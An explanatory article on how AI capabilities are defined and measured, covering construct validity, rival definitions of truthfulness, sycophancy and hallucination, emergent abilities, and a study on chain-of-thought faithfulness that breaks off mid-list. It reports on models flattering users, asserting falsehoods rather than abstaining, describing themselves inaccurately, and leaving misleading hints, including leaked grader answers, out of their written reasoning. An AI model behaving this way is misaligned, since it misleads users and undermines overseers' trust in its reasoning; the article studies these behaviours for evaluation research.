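# Evaluating an AI system under several competing definitions of one capability

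## What a capability is and how a definition becomes a test

AI evaluation measures what an AI system can do, usually with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. Many of the abilities people most want to know about, such as reasoning and truthfulness, have no single agreed test. Researchers test for each ability in several defensible ways, and the results can conflict.

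In December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the best recall on *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a factual quiz from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, answering 79% of the questions correctly. But when it didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer more than half the time instead of declining, while two of Google's Gemini 4 models did so only 4% of the time. Fable therefore ranks first if truthfulness means knowing the facts, but well below those two models if it means not asserting falsehoods.

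(The "more than half" follows from the firm's net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Fable's is 67, so about 12% of its answers were wrong, out of the 21% of questions it did not get right.)

### Why a score is not a capability

A capability is something a system can do across a range of situations, including ones nobody has tried, while a score records only how it did on one set of questions. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses the social science term "construct" for a theoretical quantity of this kind, which can't be measured directly the way height can. Evaluators have to infer it from performance, and the inference can be wrong. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on model evaluation, a model can succeed on a test without having the ability, or have the ability and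 fail because of some incidental demand of the test.

In *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) argue that capabilities are dispositions, a different category from performances. An unbroken wine glass is fragile because it would break if something struck it hard enough. Similarly, a model's mathematical capability concerns what it would do if given problems of a particular difficulty. They write this as a conditional probability, *p(v | π, θ)*, where *v* is a behaviour such as a correct answer, *π* is the features of the task and *θ* is the hidden properties of the system. To measure the disposition, an evaluator holds the system fixed, varies *π* and records how the probability changes. For arithmetic, *π* might be the number of digits or the number of steps. The evaluator has to fix that scale before testing any model, since otherwise "difficult"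 just means "whatever models get wrong". The result is a curve, which cannot be reduced to a single percentage without losing information.

They compare ordinary benchmarking to measuring the temperature of a cup of tea without a theory of heat. An experimenter dips eight crude indicators into the cup: some tubes of unknown liquid with one mark on each, a piece of chocolate, and two people's hands. Five of the eight respond, so the experimenter reports that the tea has a temperature of 62.5%. The number does track heat, since hotter tea would set off more indicators. But it depends on which indicators happened to be available, and it gives no basis for predicting anything outside the range tried. They consider a score of 62.5% on MATH, a benchmark of 12,500 competition problems, to be the same kind of measurement.

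This argument makes a stronger case against current practice than for any replacement. Voudouris and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows which features of a mathematical problem make it hard for a language model, so the scale they call for mostly does not exist. They also allow that benchmark averages are useful for engineering. Their objection applies when someone uses a model's higher score to support a claim about problems unlike the ones on the test.

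They also separate capabilities, which vary with how demanding the task is, from propensities, which vary with incentives. In the opening case, recalling a fact is a capability, but guessing when the model cannot recall it looks more like a propensity, because a different instruction or reward might change the guessing without changing what the model knows. If so, the two figures for Fable probably measure different things.

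### What "able to" means

Philosophers have long argued over what it is for a person to be able to do something, and Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt that debate to language models. They begin with the view, which they think most practitioners assume, that a model can do X if there is some set-up (a prompt, a method of sampling its output and so on) in which it reliably does X. Reliability is required because a program that prints random text will sometimes print the right answer to a sum, even though it can't do arithmetic. Success is required in only some set-up because a model may have a capability and still fail when the prompt is badly worded, just as an expert on vases may fail to identify one in poor light.

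A system can pass a test by coincidence, without having the capability being tested. Their example is Kevin, who sorts Ming vases from forgeries without error. He may have memorised the labels of these particular vases, or he may be sorting by wear in a collection where the forgeries happen to be the battered ones. Either way, his perfect record is no evidence that he can detect forgeries. Something similar happened with BERT, an early language model that did well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Three shallow rules of thumb, such as saying yes when the sentences share enough words, explained much of its success.

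Harding and Sharadin therefore add a condition. A model is able to do X if, in some set-up, it reliably succeeds when the best explanation of its output is that it was aiming at X. They call this aiming "trying", without assuming anything about intentions, and give a behavioural test for it. Changes to the input that matter for X should change the output, and other changes should not. For example, a model told to output 57 whatever the question will print the correct sum when asked for 23 + 34. It still prints 57 when 23 is changed to 24, so it was not adding. The evaluator discards such outputs before counting successes.

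The test cannot separate two capabilities that would produce the same behaviour in every circumstance. It is also limited for tasks like translation, where almost any change to the input matters. If most outputs fail the test, the few that pass are weak evidence. More importantly for comparing definitions, the analysis starts only after the evaluator has chosen an operational definition, a rule for which observable behaviour counts as doing X. It can show whether a model has an ability under that definition, but not which definition to use.

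### From a word to a number

Political scientists had this problem with "democracy" long before AI researchers had it with "reasoning". Adcock and Collier (2001), in *Measurement Validity*, divide measurement into four levels, from most abstract to most concrete. The background concept is the full range of meanings that people attach to a word. The systematized concept is the explicit formulation that a particular researcher adopts. Indicators are the procedures for scoring cases, and scores are the results. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, apply this scheme to AI, but they call the third level "measurement instruments" and use "indicators" for the variables that a definition specifies.

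Even the background concept of mathematical reasoning lacks consensus, since educators, philosophers and psychologists use the phrase differently. Benchmark builders then narrow it. MATH starts from "problem-solving abilities", while FrontierMath, a set of much harder problems, starts from AI's potential contribution to mathematical research. Builders also have to decide what to measure. Some tests count correct final answers, while others count correct steps or penalise redundant ones.

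Two teams that agree on all this can still choose different instruments. To measure how many reasoning steps are sound, one may hire mathematicians to mark them while the other uses a second model as the judge. Even with the same instrument, their scores can differ if one team lets the model write out its working (its chain of thought) before it answers and the other asks for only the answer.

Wallach and colleagues complain that AI researchers tend to go straight from the background concept to the instrument. The definition is then only implicit in the code and the choice of problems, where an outsider can hardly contest it. A teacher who thinks a test defines mathematical reasoning wrongly can challenge a written definition more easily than a scoring script. Without a written definition, odd results are also hard to diagnose. For instance, scores on some mathematical tests have correlated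 with how often particular numbers occur in the training data, which should have nothing to do with reasoning.

Adcock and Collier confine questions of validity to the lower three levels and treat disputes over the background concept as important but separate, whereas Wallach and colleagues want the same checks to inform debates about both. On Adcock and Collier's view, two conflicting results can both be valid if the tests rest on different systematized concepts.

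### Three kinds of rivalry

Two tests that share a name may differ in their concept, in their tasks or in their scoring rule, and it matters which.

MATH and FrontierMath test different concepts of mathematical reasoning. A model could do very well on competition problems and contribute nothing to research, and the two results would not contradict each other. Which one counts as mathematical reasoning depends on what the evaluator wants to know, so more data will not settle the question.

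Tests of the same concept can also use different tasks. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) describes how psychologists treat reasoning as a composite of narrower tasks: continuing a sequence, judging a syllogism, planning a search over many steps. A test made only of sequences and a test made only of syllogisms are both meant to measure reasoning, but each leaves out part of it. If a model does well on one and badly on the other, the natural question is how well each test covers the concept.

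Two definitions of a capability can differ only in how they score the same answers. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of 1,000 multiplications of three-digit numbers, which an evaluator can score by accuracy (the share of exactly right products) or by mean error (how far off the answers are on average). Suppose model A gets 900 products right and misses the other 100 by 50,000 each, while model B misses every product by one. A wins on accuracy, 90% to 0%, but B wins on mean error, 1 to 5,000. This is a ranking reversal, in which one model beats another under one definition and loses to it under a second.

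The three kinds sometimes overlap. In the opening case, the questions and answers stay the same and only the scoring changes. Accuracy divides right answers by all questions, while the "hallucination rate" divides wrong answers by all responses that were not fully correct, including refusals. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) designed *AA-Omniscience* to measure both recall and the ability to abstain (decline to answer), because most benchmarks reward guessing over abstention. The change of denominator therefore brought in a second concept. Such a change is easy to miss in a scoring rule because the rest of the test looks the same.

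### One concept or many

One radical way out of these disputes is to deny that the rival tests share a concept at all. Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist, supplied the argument in 1927. His laboratory reached pressures at which every existing gauge broke down, so he had to ask what "pressure" meant where nobody could yet measure it. His answer, later known as operationalism, was that a concept is nothing more than a set of measuring operations.

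The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) recounts Bridgman's main example, length. We measure a table with a ruler and the distance to the moon by timing light. Bridgman held that these are, strictly, two concepts and should have two names. Scientists may use one name if the procedures agree wherever both apply, but Bridgman saw that agreement only as a practical reason to share the name and did not think it proved that the two concepts were the same.

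On this view, every benchmark defines its own capability, so no two definitions compete. Revising a benchmark would also change the capability it measures. When Artificial Analysis removed from its quiz the questions that had become too easy, most models' scores fell, and the firm warned readers that the models had not got worse.

Few philosophers now accept the full doctrine. Donald Gillies pointed out that if the procedure defines the concept, every procedure is automatically valid, so nobody can ask whether a test is any good. Carl Hempel objected that concepts would multiply endlessly and scientists would lose the simple, unified account they want. By the 1950s psychologists had settled on a milder version. As Uljana Feest describes it, they used operational definitions to specify provisionally what would count as evidence of the thing they were studying. One concept can then have many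 measures, all imperfect. But Bridgman still seems right that anyone who claims two tests of "reasoning" measure the same thing has to show it.

Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is supposed to capture. Freiesleben compares three accounts of it. On Denny Borsboom's causal account, a test of reasoning is valid only if reasoning exists in the system and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Samuel Messick and Michael Kane focus on whether the evidence supports a particular interpretation and use of a score. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who set out the idea in 1955, held that a concept gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts and to observable tasks. A measure is then valid if its scores relate to other scores as those relations predict. In practice, the scores should correlate strongly with measures of the same concept (convergent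 validity) and only weakly with measures of different ones (discriminant validity).

Freiesleben prefers the web because the causal account requires proof that reasoning exists inside a model, and research into models' internal workings has so far found mechanisms mainly for narrow things like addition, while Messick and Kane offer little help in working out what "reasoning" means. The weakness in Freiesleben's proposal is the choice of web. The best-supported one describes human minds, and Freiesleben admits that reasoning may relate differently to a language model's other abilities. The causal account may also be easier to satisfy than it looks. Voudouris and colleagues also require causes, but they look for them by varying the task, which requires no knowledge of the model's internal workings.

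A measure that fails as a test of the broad concept may still support a smaller claim. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that solves International Mathematical Olympiad problems. The further a claim goes beyond that result, the more evidence it needs. The claim that the system can answer linear algebra questions from a textbook goes only slightly beyond it, and anyone can check that claim directly, whereas the claim that the system has human-expert-level mathematical reasoning goes much further.

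### How benchmark builders define their concepts

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how often benchmark builders do any of this. They searched 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, and found 2,189 whose title or abstract mentioned both benchmarks and language models. An AI model narrowed these to 522, which 29 expert reviewers then read. The reviewers kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark and answered a fixed list of questions about each.

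Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure. But 47.8% of those definitions were contested, meaning that the concept, such as "harmlessness", has many possible definitions or no clear one. So only about four in ten papers stated a definition that is widely agreed. Just over half (53.4%) gave evidence that the test measures its concept, and even an argument that the tasks resembled real work could count as evidence. Only 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models.

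These figures are approximate. Two reviewers independently read a sample of 46 papers, and their agreement was moderate (0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), which is unsurprising for judgments such as whether a definition is contested. The review also covers papers only up to 2024, so newer benchmarks may do better. Still, it shows how the choice of questions can narrow a concept without anyone noticing. Bean and colleagues use the example of AIME, an American mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a benchmark that reuses them will not predict how a model handles larger numbers. A second test of the same ability might reveal such a gap, but only 35.2% of the papers compared their benchmark with similar ones.

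## Finding and choosing the rival definitions

An evaluator first has to find the competing definitions and decide which are worth testing. Suppose the question is whether a chatbot is sycophantic, meaning it tells users what they want to hear. People who accept that description can still disagree about whether a particular reply is sycophantic, so the evaluator has to turn it into criteria for scoring replies.

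### From a word to a fixed set of definitions

The evaluator first collects uses of the capability's name from research papers, dictionaries and the people who will rely on the results. Recording similar uses separately is safer at this stage because they are easy to merge later.

Each use then becomes a criterion with a clear pass and fail. For example, a chatbot might fail if it gives a correct answer and then switches to a wrong one when the user asks "Are you sure?" In *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) distinguish between a criterion, which is what makes an output good, and a metric, which is the formula for scoring it. They warn that evaluators who confuse the two can no longer ask whether the metric suits their goal. Here the metric could be the share of correct answers that the chatbot abandons, or the share of all questions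 on which it abandons a correct answer. A chatbot that gets 10 questions out of 100 right and then abandons all 10 answers scores 100% on the first metric and 10% on the second, so the second metric makes a weak chatbot look steadfast. The written criterion should also specify the test conditions, such as the number of turns in the conversation, the system's settings and who judges the replies.

To check whether two criteria differ, the evaluator looks for cases that pass one and fail the other. For example, a chatbot fails a persona criterion if it changes its answer to a factual question to suit what users say about themselves. A chatbot that drops correct answers whenever anyone questions them, but treats all users alike, passes the persona criterion and fails the "Are you sure?" criterion. One that stands firm under questioning but gives left-wing and right-wing users different unemployment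 figures passes "Are you sure?" and fails persona. Because there are cases in both directions, neither criterion is a stricter version of the other. If the evaluator found cases in only one direction, one criterion probably would be stricter. If a careful search found none, the criteria would be duplicates for practical purposes.

The evaluator should remove duplicate definitions. For example, "Are you sure?" and "Are you certain?" probably test the same definition. The evaluator can keep both as repeated measurements, but counting them as two definitions would give the same idea double weight. The evaluator should also remove definitions that nobody would defend, such as a rule that treats all agreement as sycophancy, which would fail a chatbot for agreeing that Paris is the capital of France. An unusual definition can stay if someone who would use the result can explain why it matters to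 them.

The last step is to fix the set of definitions and the scoring rules before seeing any results. Otherwise, evaluators can easily pick whichever definition favours a preferred model. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, preregistered the study's plan before collecting data, listed every departure from it and treated later analyses as exploratory.

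### Surveying the literature: sycophancy

*Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) collects rival definitions of sycophancy. Its short review of studies that quantified sycophancy found five ways of measuring it.

| Approach | What the tester does | The model looks sycophantic if | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona prompts | Describes the user, for instance as a 38-year-old PhD candidate | Its answers shift towards that persona | Ordinary personalisation |
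| Direct questioning | Asks "Are you sure?" after an answer | It swaps a correct answer for a wrong one | General instability |
| Keyword or query misdirection | Puts misleading terms into the question | Its answer changes to fit them | General instability |
| Visual misdirection | Shows an image with text that contradicts it | It agrees with the text | Several phenomena at once, such as misreading the image |
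| Evaluation by a language model | Gives the outputs to a second model | The second model labels them sycophantic | The second model's biases |

These five approaches probably contain only about three definitions: adapting to who the user is, giving way when questioned, and going along with a false suggestion. The first four approaches are tasks, while the last is a way of scoring that an evaluator could combine with any of them. Keyword and visual misdirection both test whether false content in the input misleads the model, so they look like one definition applied to two media.

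Batzner and colleagues object, more basically, that none of the studies they reviewed measured whether people perceive the model's behaviour as sycophantic. The only study that used human raters asked them about the model's overall performance. In ordinary usage, a sycophant flatters insincerely to gain favour, so the word describes how one party treats another. Batzner and colleagues therefore recommend a narrower name, such as "agreeableness bias", where nobody has checked human perception. One research team had already made that change between the August and October 2024 versions of its paper.

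Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) supplied the missing human judgments in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*. They wanted a measure for conversations about relationships or moral dilemmas, where a model has no correct answer to abandon. They used five dictionaries and the research literature to identify nine facets of sycophancy, including agreement, hedging, deference to authority, inauthenticity and excitement, and wrote 30 statements for raters to agree or disagree with. Across three studies, 877 people each read a conversation between a user and a chatbot and rated the chatbot. The researchers then used factor analysis, which finds groups of statements that raters tend to answer alike. Eight statements remained, in three groups: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (such as excessive flattery) and excitement.

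The scale separated chatbots instructed to flatter the user from chatbots instructed to challenge the user. But factor analysis shows only which ratings go together and can't determine which of them ought to count as sycophancy. The researchers removed the statements about sincerity because these caused problems in the statistical estimates, even though insincerity is central to several of the dictionary definitions. They kept excitement, although raters associated it with favourable impressions of the chatbot. Someone who thinks sycophancy has to be insincere could therefore reasonably reject the scale and keep a separate definition.

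### Varying the parts of one schema: hallucination

A survey finds only definitions that people have already used. Another method is to write down the general form the definitions share and then vary its parts. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) does this for hallucination, the usual name for a language model's false or unsupported statements. Machine translation researchers first used the word for output unrelated to the source text. It later spread to summaries that go beyond their source, false statements about the world, and software agents that act on things that aren't there.

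Liu and colleagues argue that every such definition makes three choices, often without stating them. The reference world, *W*, is whatever settles what is true, such as a document, a database or the state of a web page. The view, *V*, is the part of that world the model can see. The conflict policy, *P*, says which source wins when sources disagree. Given these, a truth function labels each claim *c* in the model's answer to an input *x*:

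*T*<sub>W,P</sub>(*x*, *c*) ∈ {true, false, unknown}

The answer is a hallucination if at least one of its claims comes out false. A claim that comes out unknown does not count.

In the paper's opening example, a model is given the passage "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and asked where Holmes lives. It replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. In a test of faithfulness to a text, *W* is the passage, and under *P* the passage overrides outside knowledge. The reply contradicts the passage, so it counts as a hallucination. In a test of factual knowledge, *W* is the real world, and under *P* real-world facts override the passage. The same reply is then true, so it is not a hallucination. *V* can be the same in both tests, with the model seeing the passage each time.

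The reply "221B Baker Street" gets the opposite verdicts, at least on a literal reading. A model that always follows the text would therefore score higher on the faithfulness test than a model that always corrects the text, and lower on the factual test.

Changing *V* often leaves the verdict unchanged but changes what an evaluator can infer from it about the model. A model that says Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature is wrong, because Jon Fosse won. If the model had no documents, the error suggests a problem with its memory. If it had the announcement in front of it, the error suggests a problem with its reading. An evaluator can go through the combinations of *W*, *V* and *P* to look for definitions that no benchmark yet uses. Some will be pointless, such as those that pair a conflict policy with a single source.

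Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the schema leaves several choices open. Evaluators still have to decide how to split an answer into claims and how to treat hedged ones. No complete *W* exists for open-ended questions, so evaluators have to use a substitute, such as a copy of Wikipedia from a given date, and measure agreement with that substitute instead of truth.

Liu and colleagues' formula is also broader than the concept they intend it to capture. They want "hallucination" to cover only errors that come from a wrong internal picture of the world, which excludes cases where a model represents its own uncertainty but has learned to answer confidently anyway. The formula counts every false claim regardless of cause, so an evaluator who wants to separate these two kinds of error needs a definition from outside the schema.

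Benchmarks for hallucination detectors (programs that flag hallucinations in a model's output) can differ even when *W*, *V* and *P* are fixed. In *Mycelium*, Belikova and Rykov (2026) list three other differences: whether the errors arose naturally or researchers produced them on purpose, which types of error the labels distinguish, and whether the benchmark scores whole responses, single claims or stretches of text. The unit of scoring can matter a great deal. In one of their illustrations, a detector marks a single stretch of text as hallucinated, and its "span-level" score ranges from 0.27 to 1.00 depending on whether the benchmark marks errors by character, word, named entity or sentence, each with its own metric.

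### Starting from the user's purpose

Definitions can also come from the decision that the evaluation is meant to inform. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026) criticises evaluators for borrowing labels such as "reasoning" from model development and treating them as self-evident. *CIRCLE* (2026) proposes first asking the people in a particular setting what matters most to them, then turning their answers into a named risk, behaviour or value that they need evidence about.

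The next step is to find test items that fit. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) describes a search tool for this. The user describes a purpose in ordinary words, such as "writing programming functions". A language model writes three sample test questions for that purpose, because real test items resemble sample questions more than they resemble a description. The tool converts the samples into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and finds the nearest items among about 70,000 from roughly 20 benchmarks. A language model then removes the obviously irrelevant ones. The whole search takes about five seconds.

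Its first use is to show what existing tests leave out. An AI judge rated 87% of the retrieved items relevant when the purpose was writing a function in Python, but 10% when the language was Go. A company that works in Go may therefore learn little from a high "programming" score on these benchmarks.

Diddee and colleagues also tested whether different items for the same purpose rank models in the same order. They took purposes that already had a dedicated benchmark and ran eight models on both that benchmark and the items their tool had retrieved. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that are in the same order in both rankings minus the share that are in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Small samples can change a ranking by chance, so they also measured how well small random samples of the dedicated benchmark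 reproduced its full ranking, and how much lower the agreement was for the retrieved items.

For some purposes, the retrieved items preserved the benchmark's ranking of models, but for others τ was close to zero or negative. On questions about Hinduism, the models that ranked highest on a dedicated multiple-choice test could rank near the bottom on items from HellaSwag, a benchmark in which models choose the best continuation of a text.

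Diddee and colleagues read the items and found three recurring reasons for these reversals. Sometimes the format or scoring rule had changed, as with Hinduism. Sometimes the two sets had different tasks under one name. For "solving puzzles", the model had to count coloured objects in a row in one item and help a beginner with a crossword in another. Sometimes one set tested a skill in isolation while the other tested it in context, such as writing a short function versus dealing with a coding question in a job interview.

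Some of these reversals involve a poor definition rather than a clash between two good ones. The HellaSwag item that Diddee and colleagues print begins with advice on how to learn about ancient Hinduism, and a model could continue it sensibly while knowing little about the religion. Hardly anyone would defend it as a test of religious knowledge. Diddee and colleagues excluded purposes whose retrieved items human raters found mostly irrelevant, but kept those whose items were rated "partially relevant" on average. The tool is good at finding candidate definitions, but the evaluator still has to reject the indefensible ones. The eight models were also small, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, so the size of the effect may differ for the strongest systems.

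### Who should choose

A developer that chooses the definitions alone has an incentive to prefer ones its own model satisfies. An independent evaluator lacks that incentive but may not know which failures hurt people. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, point out that clinicians, teachers and lawyers often know what to look for but can't build a benchmark, while the people who can build one often lack that knowledge. Their platform lets outside experts propose a behaviour to test if they justify it with research or established knowledge in their field, and the platform's staff and software do the technical work.

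Involving more groups in choosing a definition doesn't produce agreement. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues note that groups may accept the same broad concept but disagree about where appropriate affirmation becomes harmful flattery. Such disagreements are a reason to test more than one definition, because a single averaged score would hide them.

Laypeople can write usable criteria if they get help. In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) asked 18 people with no AI training to define fairness for a model that predicts whether loan applicants are good credit risks. Fairness isn't a capability, but it is also a contested term that evaluators must turn into a test. Experts commonly take a few protected features, such as age and gender, and apply a standard metric, such as whether each group receives favourable decisions at the same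 rate. The participants first explained in their own words what fairness meant to them. They then looked at eight standard metrics and built their own criteria with a prototype tool, while the researchers programmed whatever the tool could not handle.

One participant's criterion measured how often the model recognised good credit risks among foreign workers who had made late payments in the past. Other rules in the study dealt with how the model reached its decisions, for example that gender should contribute nothing, or that foreign-worker status should matter less than credit history. A standard comparison between two groups would miss most of this. The study has limits as a model for evaluators. The sample was small, each session took about 95 minutes, and seeing the standard metrics first may have influenced what participants built, although a pilot suggested otherwise.

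*Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) distinguishes between the knowledge and the preferences that affected people can contribute. Residents of Kerala, for example, may spot errors in a picture of a local object that outsiders would miss. Even among accurate pictures, the community may prefer to be represented by some rather than others. An evaluator can check the community's knowledge against other evidence, but only needs to report its preferences as its own.

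Wallach and colleagues recommend putting definitions in writing. Users and affected groups can then help shape them without technical skill. In an example about text that demeans social groups, a colleague reads the definition and notices that it doesn't cover common slurs. The evaluator can then build the instrument, and should publish the reasons for leaving out any proposed definition.

### Definitions made for humans

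Many definitions found in a survey come from tests designed for people. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, compare using these tests on AI to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but a reading of zero would not mean the robot had died.

Psychologists calibrate a test on a particular population. In the usual model, a person's answer to item *i* is

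*X<sub>i</sub>* = *α<sub>i</sub>* + *λ<sub>i</sub>ξ* + *ε<sub>i</sub>*

where *ξ* is the person's level of the trait, *λ<sub>i</sub>* is how strongly the item responds to it, *α<sub>i</sub>* is a constant and *ε<sub>i</sub>* is noise. Comparing two populations requires measurement invariance, which means that members with the same level of the trait have the same distribution of answers, whichever population they belong to. If *λ<sub>i</sub>* differs between humans and language models, equal scores need not mean equal levels of the trait. The trait itself may not carry over either, since psychologists derived it from human behaviour.

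Similar scores are weak evidence of a shared trait. Personality questionnaires include reversed items, such as "is talkative" and "is quiet", so that agreeing with everything doesn't produce an extreme result. A model that answers 4 on a five-point scale every time scores 4 on the normal items and 2 on the reversed ones. If there are equal numbers of each, its average is 3, which is within the range of human averages in one reference sample (2.89 to 3.66). The model's score looks like an ordinary person's even though its answers didn't depend on the content of the questions.

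*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) compared models' scores on tests of sexism, racism and morality designed for people with the models' behaviour in other tasks. The correlations were weak or negative, whereas people's scores on such tests relate to their behaviour.

Writing definitions specifically for AI may not be enough. Contreras wrote 300 questionnaire items about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unwanted disclaimers, and put each one to 25 models 30 times. The answers formed five consistent traits. Contreras then compared the models' self-descriptions with ratings of their behaviour on ordinary prompts by 151 people and a panel of three AI judges. The human and AI ratings agreed moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.51, but the models' self-descriptions had an average correlation of only 0.09 with the human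 ratings. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while the human raters found it slightly more guarded than average.

With only 25 models, the individual correlations are imprecise, and verbosity was a partial exception at 0.40. Still, borrowed human concepts can't explain the gap here, so self-report is the more likely cause. Self-report is less of a problem for capabilities than for personality, because a model that solves an equation performs the behaviour being measured instead of describing it. Sühr and colleagues' worry about calibration still applies to capability tests, but it doesn't rule out human judgment as part of a definition. When Rehani and colleagues asked people whether a chatbot seemed sycophantic, they were using people as the instrument to measure the chatbot.

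### Cheap measures and scarce theory

AI has made it much easier to produce candidate definitions. Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *The Measurement Revolution?*, describe this in economics, where researchers use AI to turn text and images into data. A researcher who wants to use newspaper articles to measure uncertainty about economic policy can ask a model for many plausible scoring guides, each defining the concept slightly differently. Researchers used to struggle to find any workable measure, but increasingly they have to choose among many, and the choice can change their conclusions.

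Dell and Rambachan argue that the theory and subject knowledge needed to say what the measure is for remain scarce. Theory supplies the predictions for checking convergent and discriminant validity. Each prediction rules out some candidates, but none alone proves that a measure is right. AI can make this checking easier too, since it can also measure the related quantities. But if the theory is weak, a measure that doesn't fit its predictions may be fine and the theory wrong. In that case, Dell and Rambachan suggest going back to exploring the data for patterns before defining anything.

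The argument is about using AI to measure the economy, but it seems to apply at least as strongly to measuring AI, where theory about how a model's abilities relate to one another is less developed. *BenchBench* (2026) had language models write whole test suites and compared the resulting model rankings with a reference ranking. Agreement varied sharply with the kind of suite. Rehani and colleagues used ChatGPT to help draft their statements about sycophancy, but still needed human raters to find out which ones worked.

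## Applying several definitions to the same outputs

After fixing the definitions, the evaluator can run the model once, save its outputs and score every output under each definition. Because the model, prompts and outputs are the same in this paired design, any difference in the results must come from the definitions or from the scorers (the people or programs that apply them).

Unpaired results are much harder to interpret. For example, researchers have reported that DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model, acknowledges misleading hints in its chain of thought 39%, 74.8% and 94.8% of the time. The 39% comes from a study that used a different prompt and model version, so it could differ from the others for several reasons. The other two figures come from one study that scored the same outputs twice, so the model's behaviour can't explain the 20-point gap between them.

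Pairing is possible only if the definitions can be applied to the same outputs. Two of the sycophancy tests described earlier can't share outputs, because asking "Are you sure?" and describing the user's background produce different conversations. Evaluators have to compare such definitions indirectly, for example by checking whether their scores correlate across many models.

### A smooth improvement that looks sudden

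An early dispute about "emergent" abilities shows how much a scoring rule can matter. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) used the term for abilities that small models lack and large ones have, which nobody could predict by extrapolating from the small models. This worried safety researchers because a larger model might acquire a dangerous ability without warning.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring rule produced most of the apparent jumps. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose a model gets each token right with probability *p*, and that errors are independent. It then gets a whole answer of *L* tokens right with probability *p<sup>L</sup>*, while the expected number of wrong tokens is *L*(1 − *p*). For a ten-token answer:

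| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.80 | 10.7% | 2 |
| 0.90 | 34.9% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 59.9% | 0.5 |

Raising *p* from 0.50 to 0.80 adds about 11 percentage points to the share of fully correct answers. Raising it half as much, from 0.80 to 0.95, adds 49. The share of fully correct answers therefore stays almost flat and then climbs steeply, even if *p* rises smoothly, whereas the number of wrong tokens falls in proportion to the gain in *p*. Small tests exaggerate the effect because a model that answers 0.1% of questions fully correctly will usually score zero on 100 questions.

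Schaeffer and colleagues then tested this on four sizes of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. They collected its answers to two kinds of arithmetic problem and scored the same answers in two ways. Exact accuracy jumped at the largest sizes when the answer had four or five digits. Token edit distance, which counts the changes needed to correct an answer, improved smoothly. With more test questions, even the small models had above-chance accuracy. The researchers also found that over 92% of claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under two metrics, neither of which gives partial credit.

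The independence assumption is false, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, but the formula still roughly matched the curves. A more serious objection is that the smooth metric may not measure anything useful. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a model that answers 2724 to 4237 + 5487, when the correct sum is 9724. The answer is off by 7,000, even though changing one token would correct it. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) likewise found that, on a word-unscrambling task, edit distance correlated poorly with exact accuracy and barely distinguished hard questions from easy ones.

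Some jumps also remain when the metric changes. The 2022 paper had already shown three tasks on which performance rose abruptly under metrics with partial credit. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) measured models at successive points in training and found that performance on two multiple-choice exams rose sharply once the models' error in predicting text fell below a threshold. This happened under accuracy and under two continuous metrics. So the scoring rule probably explains many of the reported jumps, but not all.

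A higher *p* always gives a higher *p<sup>L</sup>*, so the formula changes the shape of the curve but not which model is best. The ranking can reverse only if the models distribute their errors differently, as the two models in the earlier multiplication example did.

### Three classifiers on the same reasoning traces

Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied the paired design to the faithfulness of chains of thought, meaning the degree to which the written reasoning reflects what actually determined the answer. Young gave 12 open-weight models 498 multiple-choice questions, with and without a hint that pointed to a particular wrong answer. There were five kinds of hint:

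- sycophancy: a professor suggests the answer
- consistency: the model supposedly gave this answer before
- metadata: data attached to the question contains the answer
- grader: the code that marks the question gives the answer away
- unethical: the prompt offers an answer that someone obtained improperly

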